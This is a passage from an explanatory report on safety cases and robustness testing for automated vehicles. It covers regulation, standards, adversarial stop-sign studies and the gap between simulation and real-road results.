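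There is also no minimum number of scenarios. The European Commission, in a proposal for the guidance that GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises, suggests judging coverage by the operating environment, the driving skills, the types of scenario and the traffic rules, and notes that none of these is enough alone. For example, a list could include every type of scenario and still leave out rain. In another proposal, the Commission encourages manufacturers to justify the choice and number of scenarios they use to test how the car reaches a safe state after a problem. This proposal also removes an earlier reference to statistical methods for choosing the sample size.

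### Why the rules rely on an argument

The rules rely more on an argument than on strict pass/fail tests partly because they apply to both motorway functions and city taxis. A list of tests that suited one would miss much of what matters for the other. If the list were public, manufacturers could also tune their software to it.

A strict test also needs a pass mark, and nobody has agreed on one. The Alliance quotes NHTSA's 2025 admission that the data, methods and metrics for such performance standards do not yet exist. The EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles give complexity as a reason for requiring documentation from the manufacturer as well as tests.

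Regulators have been less willing to accept a safety case in place of tests where good tests already exist. An early draft would have let manufacturers of automated vehicles use the safety case to prove stability, which existing regulations on heavy-duty braking and electronic stability control cover. The working party approved removing that option in January 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Screening for ADS vehicles* (2026).

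This flexibility means that two authorities could read the same safety case and disagree about whether 3,000 simulated cut-ins are enough, and the regulation would not settle the matter. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), from the law firm Sidley, describes the approach as an alternative to a single "bright-line" measure of performance. The Alliance objects that manufacturers must address "reasonably foreseeable" situations without knowing how many scenarios are sufficient. It has an interest in lighter rules, but the complaint is fair, because a company cannot tell in advance when it has done enough.

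### Technical standards

Industry standards give more detail on scenario evidence. They too leave most of the numbers to the developer.

| Standard | Subject | Scenario evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Hazards that arise although no part has broken, such as a camera that mistakes a shadow for an obstacle | Tests of known hazardous scenarios and a search for unknown ones, with criteria for the risk that remains |
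| ISO 34502 (2022) | Scenario-based evaluation of automated driving on motorways | Scenarios built from disturbances to perception, traffic and vehicle control; the benchmark is a competent and careful driver |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Artificial intelligence in road vehicles | Data and tests that trace back to safety requirements and represent the conditions of use |
| UL 4600 (first edition 2020) | Safety cases for autonomous products | No fixed scenarios or pass marks; the developer argues that its tests suffice and uses indicators to check its claims in service |

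Engineers can use the disturbances in ISO 34502 to build a list of scenarios systematically. ISO 21448 also requires them to look for hazards outside their list, for instance by driving on public roads or by random simulation. A newer specification, ISO/TS 5083, covers design, verification and validation in one document. BSI published it in Britain as *Road vehicles. Safety for automated driving systems. Design, verification and validation* (2025).

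### European law for factories and connected devices

Factory inspection and intrusion detection have no equivalent of the UN rules. In the European Union, three general laws contain robustness requirements, but all three largely exclude cars because vehicle-approval law covers them.

| Law | Requirement | Date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act, Article 15 | High-risk systems must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and must resist attacks such as poisoned training data and adversarial examples | 2 December 2027 for listed uses; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
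| Machinery Regulation | Control systems must withstand operating stresses, outside influences and foreseeable malicious interference that could create a hazard | 20 January 2027 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Connected products must protect their essential functions, including against floods of traffic, and limit the harm they do to other networks | 11 December 2027; reporting of exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents since 11 September 2026 |

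An amendment postponed the dates in the original AI Act, as the *National Law Review* reported in July 2026 in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

These laws set different requirements for a neural network depending on what it is used for. If a camera stops a robot arm when a person comes too close, a missed detection can injure someone, and the Machinery Regulation applies to the control system. If the camera only sorts cracked castings from sound ones, a missed crack is mainly a quality problem, and the manufacturer's contract with its customer may set a stricter standard than the law. The AI Act's "high-risk" category is similarly narrow. It includes safety components in electricity and water supply, but would not normally include an intrusion detector on a home router.

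The Cyber Resilience Act does apply to the router. It requires the maker to keep the basic functions available during an attack but does not set the share of attacks that a detector must catch. For products that fall under both laws, meeting the act's security requirements can satisfy the cybersecurity part of Article 15, but the maker still needs separate evidence of accuracy and robustness.

None of the three laws sets a numerical threshold for robustness, but Article 9 of the AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to test against measures and probabilistic thresholds they have defined beforehand. For example, the maker of a detector for the power grid would have to set a target before testing, such as catching 99% of floods with no more than one false alarm a day.

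### Favourable evidence and closed files

The main objection to safety cases is that the developer chooses the evidence. Suppose a driving function collides in one of every 1,000 close cut-ins on average. A batch of 3,000 runs then has about a 5% chance of containing no collision. A developer who runs ten batches, each with slightly different settings, has a 40% chance of getting at least one clean batch. If the safety case includes only that batch, its statistics look sound and a reader cannot see the problem. This can happen without dishonesty, for instance if engineers attribute the collisions in the other batches to simulator faults.

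A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006, a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk. Many of those involved assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for some 30 years, and they treated the safety case as paperwork. An independent adviser wrongly approved the work.

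Outsiders rarely see enough to catch such mistakes. A full safety case describes the car's design and the weaknesses its engineers found, which would interest competitors. The Alliance therefore wants confidentiality agreements for reviewers and redacted versions for the public. It also wants to stop injured people from using a company's internal safety analyses as admissions in court. Trade secrets deserve some protection, but together these measures would leave researchers and accident victims with little to examine.

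### How much the safeguards help

Defenders reply that independent people must check the case. The UN rules provide for an independent review, followed by an assessment by the authority. The Alliance argues that the reviewer should be allowed to work for the manufacturer if organisationally separate from the developers. It also doubts that any country has the expertise to assess safety cases in the depth the draft envisaged. The Nimrod adviser came from a separate company, so formal independence is not enough. The reviewer also needs the time and skill to check the case, and the authority to reject it.

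The authority can check for selective evidence more directly by running its own tests. The European Commission proposed letting assessors choose scenarios inside the operational design domain, at its boundary or outside it, and run them in simulation. If a function fails in 5% of the scenarios an assessor might choose, 20 random tests have a 64% chance of exposing it. If it fails in 0.1%, the chance is 2%. Such tests can catch a badly misleading safety case, but the manufacturer still has to provide the evidence on rare failures.

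Explicit defeaters help with the rest. If the company has to list the reasons its argument could fail and record how it dealt with each, a reviewer can look for missing reasons and ask for evidence that the listed ones were dealt with. For the clean batch, the obvious question is whether the company ran any others, which a log of every run would show. The method depends on someone thinking of the question, so the reviewer should not be the person who wrote the argument.

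Monitoring after release can reveal mistakes that everyone missed. Suppose 100 cars each drive 300 km a day on the ring road from the worked argument. The company's limit allows for three close cut-ins a day across the fleet, but the cars record about nine, so the company should notice within days that its assumption was wrong. At three collisions per 10 million km, the first collision would happen after about 111 days on average. Regulators can also restrict a service that is already on the road, as California has done with Waymo.

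Counting near misses works only if they predict crashes. GlobalAutoRegs summarises a European Commission study of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from an American driving dataset. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, and time to collision scored 0.832, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. A score of 0.883 means that a randomly chosen crash looks more dangerous on this measure than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. These measures are useful for monitoring a large fleet, but crashes are so rare that most individual warnings would still come from ordinary driving.

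Monitoring also needs data, and the companies that must store it object to the cost. In *Shaping the standard* (2026), CLEPA, the European suppliers' association, warns that excessive storage requirements would raise cloud costs and complicate vehicles.

The UN rules still have gaps. In September 2026, Britain pointed out that Regulation No. 185 contains requirements with no matching assessment provision, and assessment provisions with no matching requirement. In October, Japan raised a harder problem with end-to-end networks. Engineers have little insight into why such a network made a decision and may be unable to reproduce the decision, so the cause of an accident is difficult to establish. Under one proposal for the guidance, a manufacturer whose car helps to cause a collision during approval testing must find the cause and show that it has dealt with it. With an end-to-end network, the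 manufacturer may be able to show only that the retrained car no longer crashes in that scenario.

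## Do a model's errors become failures of the vehicle?

In the worked safety case, the company used its model's detection rate, 95% of foggy frames, to argue that its car would still brake in time. Whether that argument holds depends on what the rest of the car does when the network is wrong. Security researchers have studied this closely with traffic signs, because they can make a detector fail by altering a sign, and missed stops are easy to count.

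### Stop signs that the car still obeyed

Several research groups had published printed patterns that make a detector overlook a stop sign. They reported an attack success rate, the share of video frames in which the detector missed the sign. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) asked in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* whether a car would then drive past the stop line. They tested three published attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE, on four detectors. None of the attacks had public code, so they rebuilt two and used the original researchers' sign images for the third.

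The experiment was part physical and part simulated. The team printed the signs at full size, placed them at the roadside and filmed them along the path a car would drive, from 45 m to 4 m away. They divided the approach into nine stretches and measured how often each detector found the sign in each stretch, using at least 400 frames for each measurement.

They then fed these rates into a driving simulator. Where a detector had missed the sign in 60% of frames, the software deleted the sign from the simulated car's detections with a probability of 60%. The rest of the driving system worked normally, with tracking software, a planner from Baidu Apollo and standard speed and steering controllers. The car made ten runs each at 25, 30 and 35 mph.

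| Detector | Attack | Frames missed, clean sign | Frames missed, altered sign | Runs past the stop line |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YOLO v2 | RP2 | 66.4% | 71.2% | 0% |
| YOLO v3 | SIB | 44.5% | 53.1% | 0% |
| YOLO v3 | FTE | 44.5% | 53.3% | 0% |
| YOLO v5 | FTE | 26.0% | 41.0% | 0% |
| Faster R-CNN | SIB | 0% | 5.2% | 0% |

The fourth column is the success rate that Wang and colleagues report. The third averages their measurements for clean signs in the same way, and comparing the two makes the attacks look much weaker. YOLO v2 missed an ordinary stop sign in 66.4% of frames, mostly because the sign was too far away for it to detect, so the attack added less than five percentage points. Li and colleagues count only objects that the detector found before the attack, which would give a success rate of about 14% instead of 71.2%.

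The misses also came at distances where they did little harm. A car braking at 6 m/s² needs about 15 m to stop from 30 mph. These are the detection rates for YOLO v3 with and without the SIB attack.

| Distance to the sign | 25–30 m | 20–25 m | 15–20 m | 10–15 m |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean sign | 11.8% | 80.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Altered sign | 0% | 38.2% | 90.4% | 100% |

The attack was effective beyond 20 m, but the car still had time to stop if it recognised the sign between 20 and 15 m, where the detector found it in nine frames out of ten. Tracking software compensates for missed frames. With Apollo's settings, it registers an object after four consecutive detections and drops it only after six consecutive misses. If each frame has a 9.6% chance of a miss and frames are independent, the chance of missing any given six consecutive frames is less than one in a million.

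### How firm is the zero?

Ten runs without a violation are consistent with a violation rate of up to 26% at 95% confidence. Pooling the runs at all three speeds lowers this limit to about 10%, but they are not really repeats of one test, because a car needs almost twice the distance to stop from 35 mph as from 25 mph.

Another doubt concerns the paper's main results, which list no violations with clean signs at any speed. When the team later compared these attacks with a stronger one, they kept only the cases in which the car always stopped for a clean sign. That rule excluded YOLO v2 at 30 and 35 mph and YOLO v3 at 35 mph. The exclusions make sense, since YOLO v2 never detected a clean sign from more than 20 m away, about the distance needed to stop from 35 mph. The reported zeros at those speeds are therefore hard to interpret.

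The result also depends on how hard the car brakes. In repeat tests of the FTE attack on YOLO v5 at 35 mph, the car always stopped when braking at 6 m/s², whichever of three tracker settings it used. At 3.4 m/s², it ran past the line in up to half the runs. Gentler braking increases the stopping distance from 20 m to 36 m, so the car has to recognise the sign at a distance where the detector almost never found the altered one. Some of these violations might have happened with a clean sign too, because YOLO v5 detected the clean sign in only a quarter of frames at 35–40 m.

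The simulation probably overstates the car's performance because it deletes detections independently in each frame. Real misses tend to come in clusters, which cause a tracker to drop an object.

### An attack designed around the whole car

Wang and colleagues then designed an attack for the distances at which detection determines whether the car stops. The next table compares it with the original attacks (RP2 for YOLO v2 and FTE for the other two detectors), which had caused no violations in these cases.

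| Detector | Success over the whole approach | Success at the decisive distances | Violations with the new attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YOLO v2 | 71.2% → 87.8% | 33.1% → 84.6% | 100% at 25 mph |
| YOLO v3 | 53.3% → 70.4% | 33.8% → 65.6% | 40% at 25 mph, 100% at 30 mph |
| YOLO v5 | 41.0% → 62.3% | 26.6% → 57.4% | 10% at 25 mph, 80% at 30 mph, 100% at 35 mph |

On average, violations rose by about 70 percentage points. The new attack on YOLO v5 scored 62.3% over the whole approach and usually defeated the car at 30 and 35 mph. The old attack on YOLO v2 scored 71.2% and never did. A tester who ranked the two by their overall success rate would have put them in the wrong order. (The 10% figure needed a further adjustment to the attack. Without it, YOLO v5 recognised the sign in time at 25 mph.)

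A published attack can also cause failures without any redesign. The team tested a printed T-shirt that hides a pedestrian from a detector. The original shirt led to a collision in 47% of simulated runs on average, from 7% at 25 mph to 80% at 35 mph. The redesigned shirt led to a collision in 82%. The reassuring result for the older attacks therefore applies to stop signs in this driving system and does not mean that misses are harmless in general.

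### Commercial cars that remember a sign

Much of the same team then tested cars on sale. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, a study for the 2025 NDSS security conference, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) borrowed or rented four car models from brands among the 15 best-selling in the United States. They agreed with the manufacturers not to say which car gave which result. One car recognised stop signs, two recognised 25 mph speed-limit signs and one recognised both. They tried the same three attacks on each of these five pairs of car and sign, preparing each attack on two academic detectors, for 30 combinations in total.

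The researchers drove past each sign three times at 5 mph on the roof of a car park. An attack succeeded if the dashboard failed to show the sign when the driver needed it, which was before passing a stop sign or when passing a speed limit sign. The test measured what the car displayed and did not require any car to brake.

The attack never worked in 28 of the 30 combinations. It worked all three times in the other two, which both involved the stop sign and the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% reported in the original papers for attacks on unfamiliar detectors. Those earlier figures also did not predict which attacks would work. FTE, with a reported 89.8%, failed on every car, while RP2, with 18.9%, was one of the two that succeeded.

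The two successes show that an attack from the academic literature can stop a car on sale from recognizing a sign. The 28 failures are evidence that such attacks are impractical, since an attacker could not expect the same pattern to work on the next car. But three runs per combination are too few to estimate success rates precisely. Three failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to 63%, and three successes with a rate as low as 37%. Wang and colleagues argue that more runs would probably have given the same results, because results never varied within a combination. They also stopped at three for a practical reason, since 30 runs per sign would have taken at least ten hours per car and the daylight would have changed.

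While looking for an explanation, the team found that some cars keep a sign in memory after it disappears. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for 20 to 60 seconds, then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars behaved as if the sign were still there, every time. Ordinary tracking software typically drops an object within three seconds, but these cars apparently stored the sign's position until they had passed it. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work the whole time the car could detect it, because the car can store the sign after seeing it for only one second.

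Memory cannot fully explain the low success rate, though, because the only car without it also resisted every attack, and the only car fooled by any attack, two in all, had it. The slow driving may also have made hiding a sign look harder than it would be on a road. From 50 m away, a car takes about 22 seconds to reach the sign at 5 mph and about three at 35 mph. If an attack has a 90% chance of keeping the sign hidden each second, it hides the sign for the whole approach about 10% of the time at the lower speed and 73% at the higher.

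### Why a false sign is easier than a hidden one

Memory has the opposite effect on an attack that makes a car see a sign that is not there. One false detection is enough, because the car will remember it. Suppose the approach contains *m* separate moments at which the car could store a sign, and the attack succeeds at moment *i* with probability fᵢ. If the moments are independent,

P(sign stays hidden) = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

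P(false sign appears) = 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₘ).

The number of moments is the detection distance divided by the distance the car covers in the time it needs to store a sign. The table gives the results for ten moments.

| Success at each moment | Sign stays hidden throughout | False sign appears |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 90% | Almost 100% |
| 90% | 35% | Almost 100% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
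| 10% | Almost 0% | 65% |

An attack that works at nine out of ten moments therefore usually fails to hide a sign, while an attack that works at one in ten usually succeeds in faking one. The average success rate over the approach doesn't show this difference. For example, an attack that always works in the far half of the approach and never in the near half averages 50%, but it always succeeds in faking a sign and never in hiding one.

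Independence between moments is a strong assumption. If sunlight determines whether a pattern works, it may do so for the car's whole approach to the sign. With complete dependence, an attack with 90% success at each moment would succeed 90% of the time, whether it was hiding a sign or faking one. The true figure for hiding is presumably between 35% and 90%.

Wang and colleagues applied the formulas to measured success rates, averaging over three driving speeds and over storage times from 0.05 to 1 second. When the attacker had full knowledge of the detector, RP2's success rate at hiding a stop sign fell from 56.8% to 6.6%, SIB's from 87.1% to 45.1%, and FTE's from 47.5% to 5.2%. On six detectors the attacks had not been designed for, the average success rate fell from 39.1% to 12.6%.

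The formulas can also reverse which attack looks more effective. When the attacker knew the detector, the SIB method was about three times as good at hiding signs as at faking them in single frames. With memory included, it faked a sign in 87.6% of approaches and hid one in 45.1%. Fake signs have had less testing on real cars, and the commercial trial covered only hiding, so the higher figures for faking remain calculations.

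### Small errors on a real street

Attackers choose their errors, but weather and worn sensors do not. Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, compared model-level and system-level results for 72 disturbances, most of them natural effects such as rain, glare and sensor noise. They first applied each one to a recorded drive and measured how far the outputs changed. Then they added the disturbances to the live sensor data of a Volkswagen Passat while it drove itself at 20 km/h along a public street lined with parked cars. (They left out those that their computer could not generate fast enough.)

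The car ran two systems. One was a small neural network that turns camera images directly into steering commands. The other, Autoware Mini, uses lidar to find obstacles and plans a path around them. In the table, "steering error" is the average squared change in the steering command, and "detections kept" is the share of objects that the lidar system still found.

| Disturbance | Result on the recording | Result on the street |
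| --- | --- | --- |
| Raindrops on the camera image | Steering error 0.80 | Finished the route at the highest severity |
| Pixelated camera image | Steering error 0.10 | Turned too sharply and failed at the highest severity |
| High-pass filter on the camera image | Steering error 0.10 | Collision at the highest severity, after 96% of the route |
| Lidar points thinned out at random | 74% of detections kept | Finished the route at the highest severity |
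| Noise on the lidar points of nearby road users | 97% of detections kept | Collision at all three severities |

The car still finished when it lost a quarter of its detections, but it collided every time under a disturbance that removed only 3% of them. The researchers noticed that vehicles disappeared from the lidar system's view for a few frames. They suspect that the planner then never settled on a stable path, and that a short gap at the wrong moment may be enough to cause a collision. Such a gap barely changes the average over the whole recording.

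A low average error can also mask large individual steering errors. A change in white balance produced an average error of only 0.01, but at one point it altered the steering command by about a sixth of a turn of the wheel.

Disturbances that did more damage on the recordings still tended to cause more failures on the street, with a rank correlation of 0.56 for the camera system's steering error and 0.40 for the lidar system's lost detections. But the recordings were a poor guide to the worst cases. None of the five most harmful camera settings on the recordings was among the five most harmful on the street, and for lidar the overlap was two out of five.

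These results come from one car on one street, apparently with one run per setting, so chance may explain some rows. A run that ended after 96% of the route might have reached 100% on another day. Chance is less likely to explain the correlations, because they are based on many settings.

### When the network plans the route itself

In the stop-sign experiment, tracking software between the detector and the brakes filtered out most of the errors. End-to-end networks have fewer such filters, so their planning errors accumulate in a closed loop, as *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) explains. If a network steers slightly too far left, the next image is taken from a position human drivers rarely occupy, so the training data contains few examples of how to recover.

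Errors can also build up without any single output looking bad. *Stabilizing Trajectory Outputs in End-to-End Autonomous Driving via SC-IMM Based Teacher Signals* (2026) points out that planned paths that jump from one moment to the next can destabilise steering, even if each is close to the recorded path. *ICR-Drive* (2026) describes a similar risk for networks that follow spoken or written directions, where a misread instruction can grow into a wrong route or a traffic violation.

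According to *LaWanle* (2026), two well-known end-to-end networks, UniAD and VAD, collided in 89% and 93% of simulated near-crash runs with a stopped, oncoming or crossing vehicle. In Fang and colleagues' open-loop test on ordinary recorded drives, only 0.29% of UniAD's planned paths would have hit anything. Closed-loop testing explains only part of the difference, because the near-crash scenarios are also far harder than everyday traffic.

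In *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?*, He, Lu and colleagues (2026) damaged the input of a single network, Impromptu-VLA, and measured how its path error changed on recorded drives and how its safety score changed in simulated near-crashes. The network is a language model adapted to read a camera image and plan a path. It also receives a text description of the car's movements over the last three seconds. The table shows the results.

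| Change to the input | Path error, open loop | Safety score, closed loop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Image removed | +7.1% | −14.6% |
| Image detail reduced by 75% | +2.3% | −27.2% |
| Image detail reduced by 90% | +2.6% | −31.5% |
| Blocks of the encoded image shuffled | +4.5% | +8.0% |

Without any image, the path error rose by only 2 cm, from 0.311 m to 0.333 m. The network could evidently predict most of the recorded path from the vehicle's own recent movement, which gives no information about a stationary car ahead. In the closed-loop column, a blurred image is more harmful than no image. A tester who looked only at the open-loop column would conclude the opposite, and also that vision hardly matters.

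He and colleagues suggest that the unexpected improvement after shuffling occurred because the jumbled scene made the network more cautious. If so, a tester who took the higher score as evidence of robustness would falsely accept the network. The undamaged network was already a poor driver, colliding in 76.6% of scenarios, and other networks may react differently.

A network with much larger open-loop error does sometimes drive worse. *DriveE2E* (2025) compared five end-to-end networks, and the one with the largest path error also drove worst in the simulator. UniAD and VAD did well in both the open-loop and simulator tests.

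*ReasonBreak* (2026) treats open-loop results as an upper limit on how far an attacker can manipulate a network that explains its decisions in words. Its open-loop test lets the attacker try many changes to the input, whereas its closed-loop test allows one random change per decision because there is no time to search while the car is moving. The limit is reasonable for a single decision, but it does not apply to a whole drive, where one small deviation can lead to the next.

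### Which way the score misleads

A model-level score overstates a car's danger when the rest of the system needs only a few correct outputs and has time to wait for them. This is the case, for example, when a car approaches a stop sign, particularly at low speed, with strong brakes and a memory for signs. The score understates the danger when one wrong output is enough to cause a failure, as when the car remembers a false sign, or when the errors fall in the short period that decides the outcome. It also tends to understate the danger when the network steers directly and its errors affect what it sees next.

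Two detectors with the same score can differ in how often their errors affect the vehicle. Suppose each misses a sign in 10 of the 100 frames of an approach, and the tracker drops an object after five consecutive misses. If the misses are independent, the tracker loses the sign in about one approach in a thousand. If all ten misses are consecutive, it loses the sign every time, and at ten frames a second and 25 mph the car travels 11 m without detecting it.

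Supporters of model-level tests can reasonably answer that this is an argument for better measures, such as detection by distance or the longest run of misses, which testers could calculate from the same recordings with little extra work. In the stop-sign study, success at the decisive distances predicted violations much better than success over the whole approach. But the tester needs to know the car's speed, brakes and tracker settings to identify those distances, and a change to any of these can make the same detector safe or unsafe, as gentler braking did with YOLO v5.

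## Do failures found in simulation occur on the road?

The stop-sign study counted violations in a simulator, as did most other system-level tests so far. Whether a real car would also have run past the line depends on the *reality gap*, the difference between a system's behavior in simulation and in the physical world. Because of this gap, a simulated test can produce failures that would never happen on the road and miss others that would.

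### The parts of the gap

*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) divides the reality gap into three parts. The *perception gap* is the difference between simulated and real sensor data. The *actuation gap* is the difference in how simulated and real vehicles respond to the same commands. Both contribute to the *behaviour gap*, the difference in what the whole system does, such as the path it takes and whether it crashes.

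Testers measure the perception gap by putting the real and simulated sensors in the same position and comparing their data. They can compare camera images by structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images, and depth sensor data by the average distance between corresponding points. They measure the actuation gap by recording the commands sent to a real car, replaying them in the simulator and comparing the distances travelled and the turning circles. This test does not use a neural network, so any difference comes from the simulated vehicle.

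To measure the behaviour gap, testers run the complete system in simulation and in the real world, then compare failures and paths. A common measure for comparing paths is the *Fréchet distance*. If a person walks along one path and a dog along the other, and neither ever turns back, the Fréchet distance is the length of the shortest leash that would let both finish. One large detour therefore produces a large distance, even if the paths otherwise coincide.

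If the simulated car leaves the road and the real one does not, this behaviour gap could come from either the images or the steering. To find the cause, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco replaced the simulated parts with real ones step by step.

### One small car in four settings

They used a Donkey Car, a small open-source robot car, with a camera and a depth sensor that served as its lidar. They also built its digital twin, a simulated copy of the car and its track, with photographs of the real floor as textures. Motion-capture cameras tracked the real car's position to within a millimetre.

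The car ran two driving systems. One was an end-to-end network that the team had trained on about 180,000 real camera images. The other was a modular system that finds obstacles in the depth data, plans a path around them and follows it.

In pure simulation, both the car and its sensors are virtual. With simulated sensors, a real car drives on a real track, but the driving system receives data that the simulator generates for the car's current position. In mixed reality, the real car uses its own sensors, and software adds virtual obstacles to their data. In full reality, the obstacles are real too.

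The easy scenario had two obstacles on straight stretches. The hard one had an obstacle on a bend and another immediately after it. A third scenario used a different room, with different flooring, narrower lane markings and a background that was not in the end-to-end network's training data. The table gives the number of failed runs (those with a collision or a departure from the track) and, in brackets, the Fréchet distance from the real path.

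| System and scenario | Full reality | Pure simulation | Simulated sensors | Mixed reality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| End-to-end, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 (0.53 m) | 0 of 5 (0.43 m) | 0 of 5 (0.27 m) |
| End-to-end, hard | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 (3.25 m) | 5 of 5 (3.55 m) | 0 of 5 (0.30 m) |
| End-to-end, new room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 (3.73 m) | not tested | 3 of 3 (0.40 m) |
| Modular, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 (0.31 m) | 0 of 5 (0.32 m) | 0 of 5 (0.19 m) |
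| Modular, hard | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 (1.37 m) | 2 of 8 (1.49 m) | 4 of 8 (0.84 m) |
| Modular, new room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 (0.37 m) | not tested | 0 of 3 (0.15 m) |

Pure simulation gave the right number of failures only where neither the real car nor the simulated one failed. In the other three rows, it produced five failures that did not occur in reality and missed all seven that did.

Mixed-reality tests produced the same number of failures as real tests in every row of the table. In the hard scenario, the modular system had two collisions and two track departures, whether the obstacles were real or virtual. The collisions happened at the same place, while the departures differed slightly in position and timing. With simulated sensors, the system failed at a different obstacle, so even those two failures did not match the real ones.

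The samples are small, but chance is an unlikely explanation for the end-to-end system's results in the hard scenario. It failed in five of its ten real and simulated runs, and all five failures were in simulation. If the failures had been distributed at random among the runs, the probability of this would be 1 in 252. The equivalent probability is about 4% for the modular system and 5% for the new room.

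### Why perception mattered more than actuation

The end-to-end network failed all five hard runs in pure simulation. It failed all five again when it drove a real car on the track using simulated images, and its path was slightly further from the real-world path. With real images, the failures disappeared. The simulated steering and motor therefore cannot have been the main cause of the failures.

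The likely cause is that the network was trained on real images, so the simulated ones were a distribution shift. Their structural similarity to the real images was only 0.21 in scenes with obstacles. In the new room, the network instead did better in simulation than in reality, probably because the simulator did not reproduce the unfamiliar background that caused errors in the real room.

For the modular system, Lambertenghi and colleagues could test the explanation directly by bypassing the depth sensor and giving the planner the exact positions of the obstacles. The real car then completed all eight hard runs instead of four, and the distance between its simulated and real paths fell from 1.37 m to 0.25 m. The real sensor had detected obstacles too late, a delay that did not occur with the clean simulated data.

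The actuation gap was substantial. With the same throttle commands, the simulated car travelled 30% further than the real one. Its turning radius was 45% too small to the left and 14% too small to the right, which suggests that the digital twin was tuned on right turns. These errors probably did less harm than errors in observation, because a driving system can correct its steering when it next observes its position, but not if that observation is wrong.

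Mixed reality succeeds partly because, by design, most of each image is real, so a structural similarity of 0.93 is unsurprising. Every run also needs a physical car and a track, which limits the method to a small selection of scenarios.

### From an indoor car to a road vehicle

Tests with a small indoor car reveal little about the forces on a car at speed. In the throttle tests, the car averaged 0.61 m/s, slower than a person walks. On a motorway, tyre grip, weight shift under braking and brake temperature affect whether a car stops in time, so the actuation gap could matter much more there. The obstacles were also stationary, and the depth sensor had a range of only 5 m. The researchers acknowledge that their simulator's imperfect graphics may have widened the perception gap, but they expect similar problems, though of a different size, with industrial simulators and full-size cars.

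*Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) illustrates how large the actuation gap can be. Peak sideways acceleration in simulation was 3.5 to 11 times that of the real vehicle, but peak roll was only about a tenth. The simulated manoeuvres reached 12.8 m/s and the real ones 5.6 m/s. On the same curve, sideways acceleration grows with the square of speed, so the difference in speed could account for a factor of about five. But a faster car should also roll more, so the low roll figure points to a fault in the simulated vehicle.

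*Cam2Sim* (Jannussi, Lambertenghi and colleagues, 2026) adds some evidence from a full-size car at low speed. A network steered a Volkswagen Passat from camera images at 20 km/h along a 450 m residential street in Munich and completed all three runs. In a copy of the street in the CARLA simulator, the same network failed all three, each time after about a fifth of the route. When the researchers replaced CARLA's images with ones reconstructed from a recording of the street, the network completed all three runs again. Perception was decisive here too, although three runs on one street is a very small sample.

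### Simulators that disagree with each other

Simulators can disagree about the same road, so they can't all reproduce reality closely. In *Testing Deep Learning Systems*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Milano-Bicocca, Ali moved 32,580 roads from the BeamNG simulator to a simpler one called Udacity, preserving their shape almost perfectly. The car left its lane on 12,654 roads (39%) in BeamNG but on only 545 (2%) in Udacity, so the two simulators must have given different results for at least 12,109 roads, or 37%.

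The driver changed along with the simulator. BeamNG's built-in driver knew the exact course of the road, while the driver in Udacity was a neural network that saw only camera images. The limit for leaving the lane may also have differed. Udacity's simplified physics makes a car easier to control, but the thesis cannot show how much of the difference this explains. It does show that a pass or fail label is specific to a combination of road, driver and simulator, so a tester who reuses old labels to pick difficult roads for a new system may pick the wrong ones.

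*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025) tested the same lane-keeping network in different simulators. On one 70 m road with three bends, the network stayed in its lane in Udacity but left it in BeamNG and in the Donkey Car simulator. Results also differ between commercial simulators. *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020) repeated pedestrian-detection tests in PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, and the results frequently differed. In 45 scenarios, the detector missed the pedestrian in PreScan but found them in Pro-SiVIC.

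Agreement is rarest where testers need it most. Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026), in *SimFusion*, ran 592 scenarios in both a detailed and a simplified simulator. The verdicts agreed in 78.5% of scenarios for one driving system and 62.3% for another, but nearly all of these were shared passes. Both simulators showed a failure in only 1.7% of scenarios. When at least one of them showed a failure, the other therefore confirmed it in fewer than one case in ten. (The paper's text says that the simplified simulator mostly missed failures, but percentages in a footnote imply that it mostly invented them.)

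A simulator can also produce different outcomes from identical inputs. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) attributes this to rounding, the order in which the computer handles events, and delays between programs. Software engineers call such tests *flaky*. Estimates of their frequency vary widely. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) found 1% to 5% of its tests flaky, depending on the definition of failure, and discarded them. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) cites a study in which a third of scenarios in the CARLA driving simulator were potentially flaky. Repeating a test helps, but a few passes in a row are weak evidence that it will keep passing.

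### Using several simulators together

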